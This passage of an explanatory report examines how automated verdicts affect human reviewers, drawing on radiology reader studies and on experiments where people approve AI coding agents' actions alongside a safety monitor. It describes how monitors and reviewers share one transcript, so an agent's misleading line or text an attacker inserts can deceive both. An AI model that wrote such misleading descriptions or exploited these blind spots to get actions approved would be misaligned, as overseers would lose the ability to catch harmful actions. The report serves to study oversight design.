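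The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Its predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced accuracy among those who had confidently ruled out a finding. Bayesians would not lose accuracy in any of these groups, because they could always ignore a prediction that added no information. The losses therefore show that the radiologists made mistakes in using the AI.

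### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To identify those mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues needed the same radiologist to read the same patient with and without AI. Thirty-three radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read 50 patients first without AI and then with it. The researchers fitted their answers to this formula:

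log-odds with AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log-odds without AI

Here *b* is the weight a person gives the AI, and *d* is the weight they give their own judgment. For a Bayesian, both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio is calculated given what the person has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. At *b* = 0.26, a prediction that ought to multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by less than two.

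They call this pattern "automation neglect", and reserve "automation bias" for people whose *b* is larger than their *d*. Their definition of automation bias is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this reference, since a person can give the AI little weight on average and still follow it into particular errors.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, though it is better known as correlation neglect. They inferred it by comparing three versions of the formula, and the one that assumed independence fitted the radiologists' answers far better than the two that allowed for the shared image. Under all three versions, the estimates indicate that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The exact figure is less certain because the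 estimate of *b* depends partly on the version used, rising to 0.53 in the one that makes the fullest allowance for the shared image.

Correlation neglect can push a person in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, a radiologist puts its probability at 60% after seeing the X-ray, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure is based on the same image, so it would probably have been much higher if the signs the radiologist saw were real. The 30% should therefore make the radiologist less confident. Someone who treats the prediction as independent would take it as evidence for the finding, because 30% is twice the usual rate, and would raise their estimate to 78% if they gave the prediction full weight, or to about 65% if they gave it a weight of 0.26.

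Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often this happens by comparing, for each case, the likelihood ratio under independence with the correct one:

| What assuming independence does to the AI's evidence | Share of cases | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, strength not exaggerated | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, strength exaggerated | 52.4% | +0.032 |
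| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22 across the experiment. The average of the three changes, weighted by their share of cases, is about +0.002, which is consistent with the finding that AI made no difference on average. The researchers estimate that a Bayesian would have done better with the AI than without it in all three groups.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that people whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight always gain from seeing its predictions, though less than they could. Correlation neglect, however, can leave people worse off than if they had seen no prediction. Under-weighting can therefore explain why human review "degrades" in the sense that an aided person does worse than the AI alone, but not in the sense that they do worse than they would unaided.

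These are also averages over people who differed considerably. About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI.

### How much overlap is too much?

Amin and colleagues worked out how much shared evidence it takes for correlation neglect to do more harm than the AI does good. In their model, the truth produces many small cues, each an imperfect sign of it, and the person and the AI each have some of them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

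The person's task in the model is to estimate a number, and the score is the average squared error. Bayesians discount the shared cues and never lose by seeing the AI's estimate. People with correlation neglect count the shared cues twice, and their average error is

1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

where *a* is the precision of the AI's estimate (one divided by its variance), and *T* adds together the precision of the person's starting belief, their own evidence and the AI's estimate. The first term is the error they would have if the evidence really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

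If less than half of the AI's cues are shared with the person, even a weak AI helps. If more than half are shared, the AI helps only when its precision exceeds (2λ − 1) times the person's unaided precision, where λ is the fraction shared, and below that threshold it does harm. For example, if the person's starting belief and own evidence each have a precision of 1, the unaided error is 0.50. When two-thirds of the AI's cues are shared, its precision must exceed about 0.67 to reduce that error. An AI with a precision of 0.3 raises the error to 0.51, while one with a precision of 1 lowers it to 0.48.

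The harm in this example is modest, since the error never rises above 0.56 even with complete overlap. But improving the AI does not necessarily remove the problem. If a better model picks up more cues at random from the same pool, the person will already have about the same share of the AI's cues as before. To reduce the overlap, the AI needs a different kind of information.

Approving or rejecting an action is a yes-or-no decision. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, analyses decisions of this kind. It adds a measure of trust, β, which is 1 when a person gives the AI's evidence full weight. For people with complete correlation neglect, a weak AI does harm when the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. This limit is 50% at full trust, as before, and 75% at half trust. Lower trust therefore protects people who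 count evidence twice, and persuading them to trust the AI more could make their decisions worse.

The file transfer shows how the two mistakes can cancel out. If the reviewer treats "safe" as independent but gives it a weight of only 0.26, the multiplier of 0.2 becomes 0.66, close to the correct 0.7. The estimate falls from 17% to 12%, and the reviewer still rejects the transfer. This is luck, because if the monitor had found something the reviewer did not know, the same low weight would lead the reviewer to disregard most of that information.

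Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's response and then answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The estimated overlap was small, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

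People's evidence overlapped so little with the AI's that there was not much to count twice, and giving the AI's answer too little weight reduced accuracy more. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up following it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed it 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, however, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the people, who could also read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. The data could not show how far people allowed for overlap, but they ruled out complete correlation neglect, so the radiologists' mistake may not be universal.

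### When monitor and reviewer read the same transcript

An approval screen is probably more like the shared X-ray than the quiz, because the monitor and the reviewer often work from the same transcript of the user's instructions, the agent's commands and their results. If the salary sheet never appears in that transcript, neither can find it, and the reviewer's failure to find it is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

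The same misleading line can also deceive both the monitor and the reviewer. If the agent has written "attaching the Q3 sales figures", both may take that as a sign that the file is harmless, so their agreement rests on a single claim by the agent. An attacker who can insert text into the transcript may need only one passage to mislead both. When instructions are vague, a hurried reviewer might misjudge what the user had agreed to, just as Anthropic's monitor did.

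Suppose that out of 100 harmful transfers, 80 have some sign of danger in the transcript. The monitor catches all 80, and a reviewer who reads only the transcript catches 70 of them. The other 20 transfers get past both, because their danger lies outside the transcript. If the two sets of errors were independent, only six transfers would get past both, since the monitor misses 20% and the reviewer misses 30%. An organisation that tests its monitor and its reviewers separately could therefore greatly overestimate how safe they are together.

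Letting the monitor inspect attachments would reduce the overlap, because the monitor would have information that the reviewer lacks. If the reviewer opens the attachment instead, the monitor's cues remain just as redundant, but the reviewer gains evidence strong enough to outweigh a mistaken "safe" verdict. None of these studies measured the overlap between an agent monitor and its reviewers, so we don't know whether it usually exceeds one half.

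### Can people under-weight AI and still follow its mistakes?

Radiologists in Cologne chose the right category far less often when the suggestion was wrong, while those studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI about a quarter of the proper weight. Both patterns appear in a single experiment. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from the Agarwal study and found that inaccurate AI predictions worsened performance, both overall and on half of the 15 individual findings. The task and the display were the same, so the results can seem to conflict simply because researchers measure different things.

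A weight measures the average response to all predictions, right and wrong, while the Cologne figures for wrong suggestions cover only the AI's errors. Even a small change in a reviewer's estimate can change a decision that was close to the threshold. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of harm at 12% and then sees a mistaken "safe" verdict. If they treat the verdict as independent but give it a weight of 0.26, their estimate drops to 8% and they approve the action.

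An ideal reviewer might approve as well. With the correct multiplier of 0.7, the estimate falls from 12% to just under 9%, which is below the 10% threshold. If the transfer then turns out to be harmful, the verdict has caused a miss even though the reviewer reasoned perfectly. Anyone who learns from verdicts will sometimes be misled by them. So if reviewers do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong, that is a real harm, but it does not prove that they used the AI badly. Worse performance overall would be much stronger evidence of that.

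The weight people give an AI also varies from case to case. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI produces its answers.) Participants gave a probability, saw a label such as "More likely Over 21", and could then revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing the label and 66% after.

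On average, people gave the label too little weight compared with their own view. But when the label contradicted people who had been almost certain that someone was under 21, their average estimate of the chance that the person was 21 or older rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Bayes' rule would have raised it only to about 7%, given the AI's error rates and treating the label as independent. People who started just below 50% moved by about 8 points, when the same calculation gives about 24. The large moves may still have been sensible, because many people who felt certain had no good reason to be.

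When the label agreed with a view people already held confidently, they hardly changed that view. A reviewer who already thinks a transfer is probably harmless may react to "safe" the same way, which would limit the damage from counting evidence twice. But the photographs are an imperfect guide, because half of the people in them were over 21, whereas harmful transfers are rare and a 17% chance of harm is already enough to reject one.

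Kovach and colleagues also told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, including its accuracy for people over and under 21. This barely changed how they used the labels, so showing reviewers a monitor's error rates may not be enough to correct how much weight they give its verdicts.

The studies differ in task and display as well as in measure:

| Study | Task | AI output on display | Main measure |
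|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Choose one of five categories for a mammogram | A category | Right answers with right and wrong suggestions |
| Taib and colleagues | Find cancers in mammograms | Marks with scores | Cancers found with and without AI |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Estimate the probability of named findings | A probability | Weight given to the AI; error with and without it |
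| Kovach and colleagues | Estimate whether a person is over 21 | A label | Change in probability after the label |

People under-weighted AI whether they saw probabilities or labels, so the display does not seem to explain why they do it. Kovach and colleagues also re-analysed the radiologists' data and found signs of the same large moves when a confident prediction contradicted a confident reader. How people give their answer may matter more than the display. A shift from 55% to 45% is small on a slider, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one if the person has to choose a category.

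The task probably affects how much harm an AI error does. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists had to assess each finding by name, so they would consider a finding even if the AI gave it a low probability. In Nottingham, readers had to search the whole image, so they could more easily overlook a cancer that the software had left unmarked. No study here varied the task, the display and the measure with the same readers, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

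Under-weighting may also decrease with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was reliable or started checking its findings less carefully, since agreement would rise in either case. If reviewers of agent actions come to trust their monitor in the same way, they could lose the protection that early distrust gave them against double-counting evidence they share with it.

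## When correct verdicts make up for wrong ones

Correct verdicts can keep reviewers from making some mistakes, but wrong ones can lead them to make mistakes they would have avoided alone. The net effect depends on how strongly reviewers respond to each kind of verdict and how often the monitor is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

Let *e* be the monitor's error rate on the cases that reviewers see. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which a right verdict raises reviewers' accuracy, and *l* the number by which a wrong verdict lowers it. A share 1 − *e* of the verdicts are right, so the average change in accuracy is

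net effect = (1 − *e*)*g* − *el*

Setting this to zero gives the error rate at which gains and losses cancel out:

break-even error rate = *g*/(*g* + *l*)

Suppose right verdicts add 10 points and wrong ones take away 30. If the monitor errs on 5% of cases, reviewers gain 9.5 points from its right verdicts and lose 1.5 from its wrong ones, a net gain of 8. If it errs on 40%, they gain 6 and lose 12, a net loss of 6. They break even when it errs on 25%.

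In Skitka's flight experiment, the aid raised students' rate of correct responses by about 13 points on events where it was right and lowered that rate by about 52 points where it was wrong. These effects would cancel out if the aid erred on about 20% of events. It erred on only 12%, so the students gained five points overall. If it had erred on 25% and the students had responded the same way, they would have lost about three points.

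In practice *g* and *l* also change with the error rate, because people rely less on an aid that often fails, though they may not adjust enough. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that an aid that was right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's detection of signals, but one that was right 60% of the time did not.

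### Giving missed harms more weight

The formula counts every error equally, which is more appropriate for scoring a quiz than for reviewing agent actions. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and automated verdicts change their decisions as follows.

| | Without a verdict | With a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 6 | 9 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 98 | 49 |
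| Right decisions | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 30% | 45% |

Accuracy improves by almost five points, with 49 fewer needless rejections but three more harmful approvals. The company benefits only if a harmful approval does less damage than about 16 needless rejections, and a leaked salary list would probably do far more.

The break-even error rate also depends on the direction of the verdict. A "safe" label pushes the reviewer towards approval, so it can prevent a needless rejection when it is right and cause a harmful approval when it is wrong. A "block" label can prevent a harmful approval when it is right and cause a needless rejection when it is wrong. With the same gain of 10 points and loss of 30, if one harmful approval counts as ten needless rejections, the break-even error rate falls from 25% to about 3% for "safe" labels and rises to 77% for "block" labels. If one harmful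 approval counts as 100 needless rejections, "safe" labels do net harm once more than about one in 300 is wrong.

Harmful actions are rare, so most "safe" labels will be right, and a good monitor may stay below even that limit. Whether it does depends on which actions reach the reviewer.

### Escalation selects the hard cases

Developers usually report a monitor's error rate over all the actions it judges, but reviewers see only the escalated ones, which are often those where the monitor's confidence is lowest. Suppose a monitor judges 10,000 actions and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Of those errors, 150 are among its 9,000 high-confidence verdicts and 350 are among its 1,000 low-confidence ones. If only the 1,000 low-confidence cases go to reviewers, 35% of the verdicts they see are wrong. If a correct verdict adds 10 points and a wrong one takes away 30, the verdicts would add an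 average of 8 points across all actions but take away 4 on the escalated ones.

The rarity of bad actions has a similar effect even on a monitor that is seldom unsure. In the earlier example using Anthropic's error rates, the monitor misjudged only 0.4% of all actions, but roughly five in six of the actions it flagged.

Escalation by fixed policy avoids much of this. If every outgoing file goes to a reviewer, the verdicts the reviewer sees are about as accurate as the monitor's verdicts on outgoing files in general. A company that escalates for both reasons can therefore expect the same label to be more reliable on some requests than on others.

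### Reader studies with many errors and many cancers

The software was wrong in 47% of the cases in the Nottingham experiment. Researchers can correct for such a high error rate by measuring *g* and *l* separately and putting a realistic error rate into the formula. Reader studies also contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, which is harder to correct for because people search differently when disease is common.

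In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the women whose images the 14 radiologists read had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read just the 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. The false-positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

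The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. People might be expected to try harder with apparently real patients, yet they missed more of the cancers in the clinic. Experiments outside medicine also suggest that rarity is the cause. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

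Unaided readers in a typical reader study are therefore unusually alert. They find cancers that they might overlook at work, so the AI has fewer misses to correct and more correct readings to change for the worse. As a result, the study may understate *g* and overstate *l*. But it could also understate *l*, because a clear screen may be more persuasive at work, where readers already expect to find nothing.

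*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined the share of cancers and the effect of AI together. Three breast radiologists read screening mammograms of 758 women from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of whom had cancer. They covered each case twice and discussed anything suspicious together. Six weeks later they repeated the process with AI from Lunit, the company whose software the Nottingham team used. A score of 40 or more counted as positive, a threshold that matches the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

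| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's original screening decisions | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how many women had cancer and began to recall more of them. The original radiologists were different people, who also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, so other causes may have contributed. With AI, the study radiologists moved back towards the software's stricter standard. The same shift may explain part of the fall in sensitivity in Nottingham, where two-thirds of the cases were cancers.

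Judged by total errors, the AI helped. The radiologists made the right decision on 80% of the women instead of 74%, with 71 fewer false alarms and 23 more missed cancers. This is a benefit only if a missed cancer is no worse than about three false alarms. The ratio also would not hold in ordinary screening, where the original radiologists had recalled only six of the 379 healthy women, so the AI could not have prevented 71 false alarms.

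The AI rarely swayed the radiologists on cases they considered probably or definitely malignant. It influenced them most on cases they had rated 3, the uncertain category, and had wanted to recall. Uncertain cases are also the ones most like escalations. In the session with AI, the first reader reversed 30% of these recall decisions and the second reader 48%. About a third of the reversals were wrong, meaning the reader now passed a woman who had cancer. All of the readings without AI came first, so the radiologists might have reversed some of these decisions anyway.

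Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects AI can have on a radiologist. It can shift the threshold for recalling a patient, which trades one kind of error for the other, or it can cause more errors of any kind. They argue that a shift may be useful, for example by making radiologists more consistent with each other. On an approval screen, a shift towards approving more requests would be useful only if reviewers had been rejecting too many.

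### Results from working screening programmes

Clinical trials avoid these distortions because the patients are real and cancer is as rare as usual. The Swedish MASAI trial is the first completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. It assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

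Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before a woman's next screening round or within two years of her last one. Unlike the number of cancers found, this rate shows what a programme missed.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
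| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to check that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI group passed this test. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI lowered the rate. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

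MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can use AI without missing more cancers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of showing verdicts to reviewers, because the AI did more than that. According to Lund University, the software's risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious findings for them. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the marks. The marks might have made radiologists less accurate, while the programme still improved because the AI sent the riskiest cases to two readers.

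The study of general radiologists that Pesapane contrasted with the Nottingham experiment has the same difficulty. McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) presented the results of *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* at a conference before *Radiology* published the full paper in July 2026. They compared 577,742 mammograms from before and after five American practices adopted AI from the company DeepHealth. The 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 4.99 after it. The 35 radiologists with specialist training in breast or women's imaging went from 4.47 to 4.76, a change that could be due to chance.

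General radiologists also recalled more women, 10.4% instead of 9.06%. That is about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, which is better than their earlier rate of roughly 30 recalls per cancer diagnosed.

As a second check, the new system sent images to a breast specialist if the AI flagged them as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman. Specialists may therefore have found some of the additional cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, adds that knowing about this check may have changed how radiologists recalled patients. Hall also notes that the researchers had no data on interval cancers, so we know that the programme found more cancers but not how many it missed. The study's lead author works for DeepHealth. Because the study compared results before and after the change, anything else that changed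 in 2022 could also have contributed.

Results from other countries are similar. *Artificial intelligence–driven multimodal fusion for precision diagnosis and personalized management* reports that radiologists in South Korea's national programme who read 24,543 women's mammograms found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in the recall rate. In the United Kingdom, the GEMINI study's main way of using AI detected 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading without increasing recalls, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

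### The precedent of computer-aided detection

An earlier generation of software also had promising results. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography, which marked possible cancers for the radiologist to check. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of mammograms, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports.

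One of the early reader studies, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, gave 19 radiologists 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had originally missed. They identified 32.2% of the cancers without CAD and 42.1% with it. With CAD, they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. The software marked only 16 of the 31 cancers and placed an average of 2.8 marks per case.

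The gain disappeared in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues compared 43 American facilities, seven of which used CAD. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% with CAD and biopsies rose by 19.7%, but radiologists did not find more cancers. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, also found slightly more recalls and no change in sensitivity.

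In 2015 Lehman and colleagues published another large comparison, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Among 323,973 women, sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. For the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD, the odds of detecting a cancer were 47% lower with it. With that reduction, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78%.

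This last result is the best evidence from everyday practice that an automated aid can make professionals worse overall. It compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, so differences in skill between them can't explain it. But CAD use wasn't randomized, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the effect could be close to zero.

Laboratory results can also be too optimistic. CAD's reader study suggested gains that never appeared in practice, whereas the Nottingham and Karolinska experiments suggested losses that did not appear in MASAI. Because the errors run in both directions, no single correction would make laboratory figures match those from practice. Pesapane blames CAD's failure on how hospitals evaluated it, introduced it and used it to read scans, and warns that the conditions for another such failure are in place. The newer software at least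 has the support of a large randomised trial, while most American radiologists had adopted CAD on what Lehman and colleagues call "sparse evidence".

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Outside radiology, researchers have compared people with and without AI in hundreds of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the agents included 420 papers. Both analyses express results as Hedges' *g* (unrelated to the gain *g* above), which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

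| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first row, which covers the second meaning of "degrades", shows that people usually do better with AI than without it. The negative numbers in the second row mostly reflect cases in which the AI was stronger and people didn't follow it often enough (the third meaning), so they aren't good evidence that AI makes people worse.

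An example in the 2024 paper comes from an earlier experiment that used the same display for three tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73%. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, while the AI alone was right 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

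Across the 2024 experiments in which people were stronger than the AI, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46. That would be encouraging for escalations, where a skilled reviewer may well be better than an unsure monitor. The 2026 analysis does not confirm such a large benefit. It found that AI helped people by a wide margin when it was stronger than they were, but not when it was weaker. The conflict is unresolved because the later analysis covers different experiments and newer AI, and only 171 of its 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone.

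The averages have other weaknesses. Results varied greatly between experiments, and in the 2026 analysis small experiments reported larger benefits than big ones, which can happen when unfavourable results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the deficit against the better of the two disappeared when the 2024 data were limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The deficit returned in the newer experiments, which suggests that better AI has not removed it.

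### When a verdict could leave reviewers worse off

The claim that automated verdicts degrade review, in the second sense of the word, is wrong in general. In most experiments people did better with AI than alone, and modern screening programmes have found more cancers with it. But an approval screen could easily be an exception. The screening programmes used AI on every patient, including the many easy cases where it is nearly always right. If reviewers see only the cases on which a monitor is unsure, they lose most of those gains and keep most of the errors. The experiments also mostly measured accuracy, speed or quality, and the average score can improve even while the number of harmful approvals rises.

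Reviewers might learn to handle a weak monitor if they found out when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Measured against the better of the person and the AI, the combination scored +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment varied only the feedback, so this is only weak evidence that feedback helps.

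Even if feedback helps, reviewers using approval screens are unlikely to benefit much, because they tend to hear about needless rejections but not about harmful approvals. They would then learn from experience to distrust the monitor's warnings and trust its reassurances.

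## How people approve agent actions when no verdict is shown

A wrong verdict can only make reviewers miss problems they would have caught without it. In Nottingham, the median radiologist working alone found 71% of the cancers that the software missed, so wrong verdicts could have caused many more misses. The largest experiment on agent approvals suggests that people catch a far smaller share of problems when reviewing agent actions.

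### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment and announces that an automated check, the Claude Code monitor described earlier, would replace most approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They approved or rejected the agent's requests with no verdict on the screen. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

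Testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the check allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were blocked by both.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
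| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

One way to combine the two judgments is to block a command whenever either the tester or the check flagged it. This would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone.

Testers blocked about 5% of the commands that the check missed (6 of 116) and 15% of those it caught (137 of 937). If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless, which made them hard for both the testers and the check to catch. The 5% is a rough estimate, since with a sample of 116 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The post also doesn't give the number of different commands used in the experiment. If most of the misses came from two or three commands, the result may not apply to others.

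People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command's position was random.

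The artificial setting could have lowered the catch rate, because approving a destructive command put none of the testers' own code or data at risk. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The testers' expertise is also unclear. The post calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers".

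Anthropic makes the product that did best in the comparison, and it published the result while making that product the default. The post does not report how many harmless requests the testers or the check blocked in the same sessions, so a high catch rate is hard to judge. A reviewer who rejected everything would also catch every dangerous command. Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not make them safe, but notes that the check still misses 11%. He also wants independent confirmation of the post's separate claims about attacks hidden in the content an agent reads.

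Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how well people review.

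### Why users reject plans but not prompts

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, approved 97.1% of prompts in a one-week sample.

These rates don't prove that people approve requests without looking. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A reviewer who rejected 3% would then be rejecting 30 times as many requests as necessary, and could still miss every harmful one.

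A better clue is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This shows that these users push back when a question concerns what they want. A plan also describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt typically asks about one technical step. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions, because a rejected plan usually isn't dangerous and the user may simply want the work done differently.

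Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls the least informative kind of display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that human review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports fall into both groups. Better screens might help, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four of them in an experiment with 80 volunteers and 960 decisions.

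Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. A verdict cannot weaken human review where users have already switched approval off.

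### What developers report about their own reviewing

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than these figures suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were always similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said "I'm not going to read anything".

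In the same survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown, so either the two groups differ or people overrate their own vigilance. Salerno and colleagues suspect that respondents overrated theirs in at least one answer, and think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than reported.

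Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% of them often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers were most cautious about actions involving secrets and other sensitive files, but 21% often approved those without close review too.

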